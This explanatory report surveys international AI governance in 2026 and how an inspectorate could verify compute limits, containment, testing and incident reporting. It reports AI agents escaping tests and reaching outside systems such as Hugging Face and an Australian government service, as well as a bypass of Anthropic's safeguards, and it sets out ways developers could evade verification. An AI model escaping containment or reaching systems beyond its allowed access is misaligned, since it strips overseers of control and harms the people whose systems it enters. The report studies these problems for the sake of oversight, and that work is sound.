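| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories, including China | Founding agreement signed July 2026 | None among China's stated aims |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Two governments | Agreed September 2026 | None announced |
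| White House accord | Six American companies | Signed September 2026 | Outside auditors, voluntary |

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

At the UN, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and governments discuss what to do about it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. They started in February 2026 and wrote their preliminary report in about six weeks, Ressa told reporters at a UN briefing on 1 July.

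The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to the panel's figures reported in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). An agreement that neither country joined would therefore cover only about 10% of this computing power.

The panel also found that the capacity of AI agents to do software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months. From one annual report to the next, it would therefore grow by a factor of between

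2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 and 2^(12/4) = 8

The panel plans shorter briefs on particular subjects in between, which should help a little.

At the briefing, a reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to test models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa thought the report was usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it prescribes nothing. She also said that members had negotiated compromises, so the text contains only what they all accepted. This is a sensible way to keep rival governments reading the same document, but such a panel is unlikely to tell a government that it has broken a commitment.

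One of the planned briefs is on how effective governance instruments are, which may bring the panel closer to judging commitments. It has also commented on a specific incident. In July OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel called this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people might lose control of AI, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

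Money may be a problem, as it is for the OPCW. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said at the briefing that members do not always pay in full or on time. The UN also used to have to return "unspent" money it had never received. The General Assembly changed that rule the day before the briefing, but only on a trial basis.

The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with companies, researchers and civil society groups also present. Its organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that ranked building countries' own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. If the Dialogue follows its members' priorities, it may therefore spend much of its time on access to AI. Poorer countries reasonably want that access, but discussing it does little to restrain developers.

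The Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly will hold an informal meeting on 15 December 2026 to build support for it. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that the scientific panel has a longer remit than the forum meant to use its reports. Guterres, one of the Dialogue's main advocates, will also soon leave office as UN secretary-general.

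UN officials do not expect binding rules soon. Tomas Lamanauskas is deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology. He said that such rules were essentially unachievable in the present political climate, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*

Meanwhile, the ITU is working on technical standards. It adopted one for benchmarking large AI models in March 2025, and its security group's projects on AI agents grew from eight to 25 in a year. A standard can specify how an agent proves its identity and what records it must keep, both of which an inspector would need. Governments decide whether to make these standards mandatory.

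Chinese institutions are prominent in this work, and a state-backed Chinese academy leads the push for shared tests of AI models. Stokel-Walker notes that whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as safe. If Western governments dismiss standards meetings as routine technical work, they could end up having had little part in writing the only agreed way to measure a model.

### The organisation in Shanghai

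China is also setting up its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. The United States and the EU countries did not sign. Such agreements usually need ratification to take effect, and it is unclear how many signatories have ratified this one.

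China says the organisation will promote international cooperation and global governance of AI, and its officials present it as a platform for joint innovation. Neither aim requires anyone to check what members do. A permanent headquarters in Shanghai would give the organisation continuity, but it could still become what Gray calls a zombie.

Members could later authorize the Shanghai body to check compliance, much as the OPCW's members expanded its role by asking its inspectors to identify those responsible for chemical attacks. The most important developers it could check would then be Chinese, so it would have to judge companies from the country that founded and hosts it. It would not be able to check American companies.

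The United States leads a different group, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, including chips and critical minerals. The group is based on a non-binding declaration that had 24 signatories, including the EU, by the end of June 2026. It deals with who makes and gets the hardware, so it does not limit how members use it. If governments agreed to count AI chips, however, they would need several members to cooperate.

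### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI in New York in September 2026. It was the first time they had done so in their trade negotiations, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Days later Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two presidents agreed to continue the talks.

The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The dialogue is to meet again by November. The summit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought its working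 groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

Bessent gave a fuller account in a speech on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command." He also described a direct channel for each side to alert the other to serious incidents. China's public summary of the dialogue did not list testing or human control as areas of work, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

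Beijing has said little about the schedule. When a reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, the foreign ministry referred the question to another department, Wallstreetcn reported. Taiwan's United Daily News later gave 27 November as the date of the next round, but it is uncertain whether the meeting took place.

Even less is public about the incident channel. As of mid-November, the two governments had not said who would staff it, which incidents would count, or what either side should do after an alert. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, noted that Bessent did not say in his speech whether the channel was working yet.

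These details will decide whether the channel is useful. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. Australia's prime minister confirmed it in September. A friendly government can tolerate a delay of about three months, but if the same thing happened to a Chinese government system, Beijing might have hours to decide whether it was an accident or an American attack. The political scientist Christopher LaRoche, as summarised by EconoTimes, warns that without shared criteria for alerts, a technical event could be mistaken for an attack.

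A government also has to want to send the warning. Suppose admitting an incident would do it 5 units of harm through embarrassment, and a misreading by the other side would do it 100. If there is a 10% chance that the other side notices the incident and misreads it, the expected harm from staying silent is 10, so the government should report the incident. If the chance is only 2%, the expected harm is 2, so the government keeps quiet. A channel without monitoring will therefore work best for incidents that the other side was likely to notice anyway.

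### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions." AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the trip's main achievements.

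VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks mentions the agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account said the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, but it mentioned no limits on military systems, as the Czech site Centrum.cz noted in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding goes much further than that, but only if Beijing interprets it as Bessent does.

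TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be extremely hard because satellite images cannot show whether an officer or a program approved a strike. An inspector who examined a command system closely enough to find out would learn things that no army wants a rival to know, an extreme case of Coe and Vaynman's problem. In the deterrence inequality, the chance of detection (p) is close to zero, while the gain from cheating (g) could be large in a war where the faster side wins.

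A government could also keep the promise in name only. If software proposes 600 targets an hour, one officer approving them all has six seconds for each. Kitsch Liao, an Atlantic Council analyst quoted by VOA, expects commanders under pressure to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands. The leaders have not said whether a human would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

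### How long the arrangement might last

For now the US–China arrangement depends heavily on Trump and Xi. In Shenzhen Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things," and Trump has two years left in office (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). The AI talks also started inside trade negotiations, which gives leaders something to bargain with when relations are good, but means that a quarrel over tariffs or chips could stop the AI talks too. Washington tightened its chip controls days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the two countries' trade truce is due to expire on 10 January.

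Military contacts between the two countries are more regular. One working group met in Washington in early November to discuss crisis communications, and another met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). But a memorandum on preventing accidents has moved slowly because American officials disagree about it. An AI working group that met on a fixed schedule would be a modest improvement on waiting for the presidents to meet.

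Leaders' attention is also unreliable in larger groups. Ministers updated the G7's reporting scheme for AI companies in May 2026, but the leaders' texts from the Évian summit a month later did not mention it. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December (Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*). Sources said the United States had hollowed out the summit's agenda and treated it as a setting for that meeting (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*).

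### Promises to the White House

The American government has far more power over the leading AI developers than any international body is likely to get, but it mostly asks them to cooperate. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary system in which developers give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Tanner and colleagues note that it does not directly mention testing and gives only a consultative role to the federal standards institute, whose AI centre tests models.

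On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments, which let each company decide how far to involve outsiders, so the auditor is probably the most important addition. It is unclear whether any company has appointed one. If companies choose and pay their own auditors, the arrangement will have the same weakness as the outside reviews that Anthropic and G42 promised earlier.

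The government can also act much more forcefully. In June, after a report that someone had found a way around Anthropic's safeguards, it ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. No voluntary accord has had a comparable effect. But the order raised questions about what evidence the government had and how anyone could review it, and users in other countries lost access because of a decision by a government they had no part in choosing.

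### What governments say they want

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes," according to Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*, a report for The Epoch Times. The two positions are compatible if he accepts limits he negotiates himself and rejects those set by an international body. Bessent was clearer about priorities, saying of the AI race, "We must stay ahead." At the Geneva Dialogue, a White House adviser spoke about adoption, economic growth and deploying AI in ways that preserve liberty.

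China presents itself as the defender of cooperation. In November its foreign ministry responded to an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. The ministry called AI the common wealth of all humanity and warned against ideological dividing lines and closed, exclusive circles, China News Service reported. Beijing has also called its dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026)). These statements commit China to talks but not to anything another country could verify.

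The EU wants more rules on AI than either the US or China. In Geneva its representative, Roberto Viola, called for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. But the EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems in its own AI law by 16 months, which makes it harder for it to press others to act quickly.

Some governments besides those of the United States and China want to go further. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which calls for mandatory testing before release and for UN members to explore a new international institution. Twenty-two leaders signed it, including the president of the European Commission and the leaders of Canada, Germany, Australia and Singapore, but not those of the United States or China. Five days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan,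 proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards and named distrust between countries as the obstacle. As a modest starting point, he suggested comparable tests and shared reports of incidents.

Several of these governments are also pursuing other options. Australia signed the Finnish and Norwegian call and then agreed in November to set up its own AI dialogue with China, according to United Daily News. Germany and the EU signed the call after joining Pax Silica in June.

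Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, supports Singapore's proposal. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed its declaration, which argues that countries without major AI companies are building AI into public services with no say over how others develop or release it. The General Assembly could open negotiations without the two leading powers, but the treaty would not bind those two, which have nine-tenths of the largest machines. The treaty's members would have more leverage as customers, because they can set conditions for selling AI in their markets, as the EU already does.

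## What an AI verification body could check

A UN convention like the one Singapore proposes would still need someone to check that developers and governments follow it. Since September 2026, several leaders and a large group of scientists have called for a new international body, though they differ on how much it should do.

### Proposals for an inspectorate

The IAEA is the best-known template for an AI verification body. An agency built like it would collect declarations of chips and AI models, send inspectors to check them, and report breaches to governments. More demanding commitments would need better checks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances in AI while keeping current, safe applications available. A state that secretly carried on would pull ahead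 of everyone who had stopped. The gain from cheating (g in the deterrence inequality) could therefore be enormous, so the chance of detection (p) would have to be high.

An international body could instead check national regulators, which would in turn check the companies. The UN's civil aviation agency audits how well each country supervises its airlines, and other governments can restrict airlines from countries that do badly. The Financial Action Task Force does something similar for money-laundering controls. An AI version would certify that a country has a competent regulator with access to the country's AI developers, and members could refuse to sell chips to countries without a certificate.

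This design would keep developers' secrets in their own countries, which might make it easier for the United States and China to accept. It would work badly if a government wanted to break the rules, because its own regulator would be unlikely to expose it. The body might also treat powerful members leniently. The Financial Action Task Force, for example, has never grey-listed the United States.

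*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the Finnish and Norwegian call, describes an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed." The leaders who joined the call left the institution's design open. They did not set the thresholds or create an agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes. Britain and France were not among the first signatories.

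Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said he would personally prefer something like the IAEA within the UN, but did not want anyone to reject the idea because of the UN connection. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hoped the G7 and G20 would take it up. The Romanian site DCNews reported both remarks in *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale*.

About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made a narrower proposal on 13 October. They want a body that sets standards for containment (measures that keep an AI model from reaching outside systems) and maintains a registry of serious security incidents. They also want developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

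Other politicians have similar ideas. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a "technology stability board" to regulate testing and release (BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together governments and seven companies to support independent evaluations and better incident reporting, but his office mentioned no timetable or penalties (Libnanews' *International security of the AI*). Two weeks later, António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risk, with "independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)).

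### Which commitments outsiders could check

What inspectors would need to see depends on the commitment. The table sorts five possible ones, very roughly, from easiest to hardest to check.

| Commitment | What inspectors could establish | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training compute | How many chips a developer has, where they are and how hard they work | Secret or scattered chips; better algorithms |
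| Security and containment | Whether a test system has an outside connection, and who can use it | Lapses between visits |
| Testing before release | Whether a test took place, on which model and with what result | Dangers the test misses; use inside the company |
| Incident reporting | Incidents that victims or employees notice | Most others |
| Limits on use | Large deployments on declared chips | Small-scale and many military uses |

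A verification body could start with compute, the processing power behind AI, because large numbers of chips are hard to hide. Baker and colleagues point out that the alternatives are harder to track, because electricity has many other uses and data and algorithms take up very little space.

An inspector can check containment without knowing how capable the model is, by looking for a link between the test system and the internet. Some recent escapes involved ordinary mistakes that an inspector might have found. Anthropic's models reached other organisations' systems after a configuration error gave them internet access, according to Biometric Update. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes the scientists as calling some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices." But somebody can open a connection minutes after the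 inspector leaves. Employees could fill part of this gap, because they know whether the company applies the security rules that affect their daily work.

A rule on testing before release would come too late for some dangers. The escapes that Biometric Update describes all happened during developers' testing, before any customer had used the systems. Governments can also deny testers access. CNA reported that, until October, the Trump administration blocked American labs from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models.

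Incident reporting is hard to check when an incident has no visible effects. A victim may notice if an escaped agent breaks into their network, but if the agent does no obvious damage, the company may be the only one that knows it escaped.

Limits on use are the hardest to verify because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Baker and colleagues think that monitoring built into chips, or attached to the links between them, might reveal small-scale use, though power sensors, whistleblowers and interviews probably would not.

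### A training run in chips and days

Suppose governments agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips carry out. California's Senate Bill 53 uses the same figure to define the models it covers. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, manages roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so the largest permitted run would take

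10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A developer could finish the run in 100 days with about 29,000 chips. At $30,000 each, a price that Baker and colleagues cite, the chips alone would cost about $870 million. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site would need about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes use. A run of this size therefore involves large purchases, a major power connection and a building that satellites can see.

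A register of chips would make diversions easier to spot. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips, from the factory to the scrapyard. Suppose a register lists 2 million chips and a state has secretly moved 29,000 of them. An inspector who asks to see 200 at random has about a 95% chance of picking at least one of the missing chips. This is much easier than finding five false containers among 100, because the cheat has to divert so many items. But the register has to be complete, and the identifying numbers have to be hard to forge. Chips that companies sold before the register began would be a serious gap.

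### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues split the inspectors' job into four questions. Did the developer do the computing it declared? Does the result comply with the rules? Did the declared chips do anything else? Are there chips that nobody declared? A cheat will look for the question that inspectors answer worst, so the overall chance of detection is roughly the lowest of the four:

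p ≈ min(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄)

If inspectors would catch 90% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data centres, p is about 20%.

The answer to each question should therefore have more than one source. Suppose whistleblowers have a 30% chance of exposing a hidden data centre, spies 40% and checks on chip sales 50%. If these chances are independent, at least one method succeeds with probability

1 − 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 79%

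Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions. The layers are unlikely to be fully independent, because a state that keeps its employees quiet is probably also good at deceiving spies. The table gives Baker and colleagues' view of each layer in 2025.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a signed record of what it ran | Early versions existed, probably open to hacking |
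| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | Needed research and new hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters show whether declared work accounts for the power used | Needed research and manufacturing |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start with little preparation |
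| National intelligence | States use spies and intercepted communications | Already existed |

Features inside the chip that record its work would give inspectors the clearest view. Britain's AI Security Institute has already used such features in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined. Making them withstand a hostile state would be much harder. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Manufacturers usually cannot repair flaws in hardware, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

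Network taps avoid some of these problems because inspectors and the inspected state can examine the devices together. But the strongest version would require new designs for the hardware around the chips. The taps would also be useless if the company encrypted the traffic and kept the key.

Power sensors are simpler, and inspectors could combine them with reruns of parts of the training. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen segments on computers they trust. If 5% of the segments were false, 60 reruns would have about a 95% chance of including at least one false segment. A dishonest developer might fabricate segments that pass this check, so inspectors would also need other tests for fakes.

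Reruns cannot reveal a second, undeclared model, so inspectors also need to know whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. If a company has 300,000 chips and sensors that measure their total work to within 10%, the uncertainty equals the work of 30,000 chips, enough to hide the whole 10^26 run. The IAEA has the same problem with plutonium at large processing plants.

Whistleblower programmes work better when more people know about a violation. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting a breach, at least one would do so about 76% of the time. With 20 people, the chance falls to about 10%, and a government would choose those people carefully. As AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people may need to know.

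Baker and colleagues expect that evading the technical layers will remain possible until researchers make substantial progress, and they see secure replacement chips as a longer-term option. Funding for the problem was very low. One leading approach to secure hardware received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, less than a twentieth of the OPCW's annual budget.

Some hardware could also help enforce commitments. Designers could make chips slow down unless they regularly received a digital licence, which an international body would issue only to owners who complied. That body could then both detect a breach and impose a heavy penalty, which none of the historical regimes could do. But whoever controlled the licences could also shut down much of a country's AI. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, which would reduce this danger but could recreate the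 Security Council's veto problem.

### What a compute limit misses

A developer could spread the 29,000 chips over 100 sites, each with 290 chips and a power draw of about 0.4 megawatts. None of these sites would stand out much in a satellite image. This kind of distributed training is harder to run, but developers are getting better at it. Chip tracking and whistleblowers could still expose it. If training became practical on thousands of ordinary consumer machines, inspectors would have to depend mainly on people disclosing it.

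Better algorithms would weaken the limit even if everybody obeyed it. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take an eighth as much in two years, which about 3,600 chips could supply in 100 days. In four years, about 450 chips could train it in the same time. Inspectors could correctly report that nobody had broken the limit while many more developers built models with the ability that worried governments.

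The parties could lower the limit each year, but inspectors would then have to search smaller and smaller computer rooms. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit is likely to work indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced systems first, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

The training total also leaves out computing at the time of use. A developer can get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem or by running many copies together. The rule would have to specify whether the total includes computing that one model uses to produce training data for the next. Power readings can roughly distinguish training from use but can't show what kind of training or use is taking place.

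### IAEA tools, one at a time

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, sets aside whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI" and asks which of the agency's methods would transfer. She assessed 24 tools by how complex they are, whether they need cooperation between countries, who would want them and how soon they could start. She discusses three in detail:

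| IAEA tool | Nuclear use | AI version | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System | Gathers news, research and social media posts twice a day for analysts to check | Public database on models, companies and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme | States report more than they must, such as extra trade data | Developers publish compute use, incidents and safety test results | Medium |
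| Physical Inventory Listing | Operators list all nuclear material at a site | Operators confidentially list chips and other hardware at a data centre | Low |

The ratings mostly reflect how much authority each tool requires. Independent researchers could build the database without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting needs willing companies, though Krawec thinks the threat of legislation could encourage them. Compulsory hardware lists would require a central body with the power to demand them.

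Reviewing public information is the most feasible tool but the least likely to catch cheating, because a developer hiding a violation will not announce it. METR and The Midas Project already collect public information on company promises, but this information has not settled the disputes over Google and Anthropic. The IAEA gets more out of public information because it can compare it with what states report and what inspectors find.

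Krawec suggests starting with an international research initiative on verification, perhaps within the OECD. That would be quicker than negotiating a new treaty body, but China is not an OECD member.

### Objections to an inspectorate

Critics of the nuclear analogy often begin by objecting that inspectors can weigh plutonium but have no comparable unit for a model's abilities. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that rules can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Regulators took a similar approach with oil tankers' ballast tanks.

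But a rule can be easy to check and still fail, as the whaling quotas did. Baker and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out how to write technical rules that reliably prevent the harms governments care about. The objection is therefore serious for limits on compute or test scores. It matters less for containment, where what inspectors can see is close to what governments want to prevent.

Software also spreads more easily than uranium. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, told the Russian news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI version of the IAEA is unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control. He is right about finished models, which a developer cannot recall once others have copies. But chips cannot be copied the way software can, so inspectors could still monitor the computing used to build large new models.

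Some inspection work takes little expertise. An IAEA inspector does not have to design reactors to count fuel assemblies, and almost anyone could learn to check a chip's serial number. Judging whether a safety test is meaningful is much harder. Inspectors might need skills equal to the developers' for that, and an international agency would struggle to match what AI companies pay. Baker and colleagues suggest that experts write some tests in advance as software and that AI agents might eventually run others. Inspectors could wipe an agent's memory afterwards, so unlike a human expert, it would not retain what it had seen. But one of the inspected companies might have built the agent, so the inspectors would need a reason to trust it.

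Companies and governments also worry that inspectors will steal secrets. Baker and colleagues propose a secure computer room to reduce this risk. The inspected state would guard the outside and control what leaves, while inspectors ran the machines inside and took away little more than a pass or fail result. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so inspectors who could remove only 1 megabyte per visit would need 2 million visits to copy it. The room would protect training methods less well, because a valuable idea might fit on one page. Hostile states have not yet tried this approach, but if it worked, inspectors could learn more about compliance without learning more that would help a rival, which would ease the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

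AI advances faster than governments negotiate treaties. At the rates reported by the UN's scientific panel, the capacity of AI agents would double three to six times during a two-year negotiation. To keep up, governments could put numerical limits in an annex that members can change by vote, and they could build equipment before a treaty takes effect, as they did for the comprehensive nuclear test ban. Baker and colleagues add that the Cuban missile crisis led to fairly quick cooperation between enemies, but the partial test ban that followed came only after both sides had set aside their dispute over inspectors.

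The hardest objection to answer is that governments do not agree on the risk. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in October that its existing AI law can deal with rogue systems, less than three weeks after the European Commission's president signed the call for a new institution. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed in November that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. Scientists disagree too, and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the scientists' letter and thinks the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures.

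Governments that disagree about the risk of catastrophe can still object to having a foreign company's AI agents in their networks. That gives them a reason to support containment standards and an incident registry, even if they share LeCun's view of the cause. They have much less reason to accept a compute limit, which would restrict the leading developers most. Baker and colleagues think a near-disaster or clear experimental evidence might persuade them. The escapes in the summer of 2026 were widely reported, but so far governments have responded mostly with joint statements and voluntary agreements.
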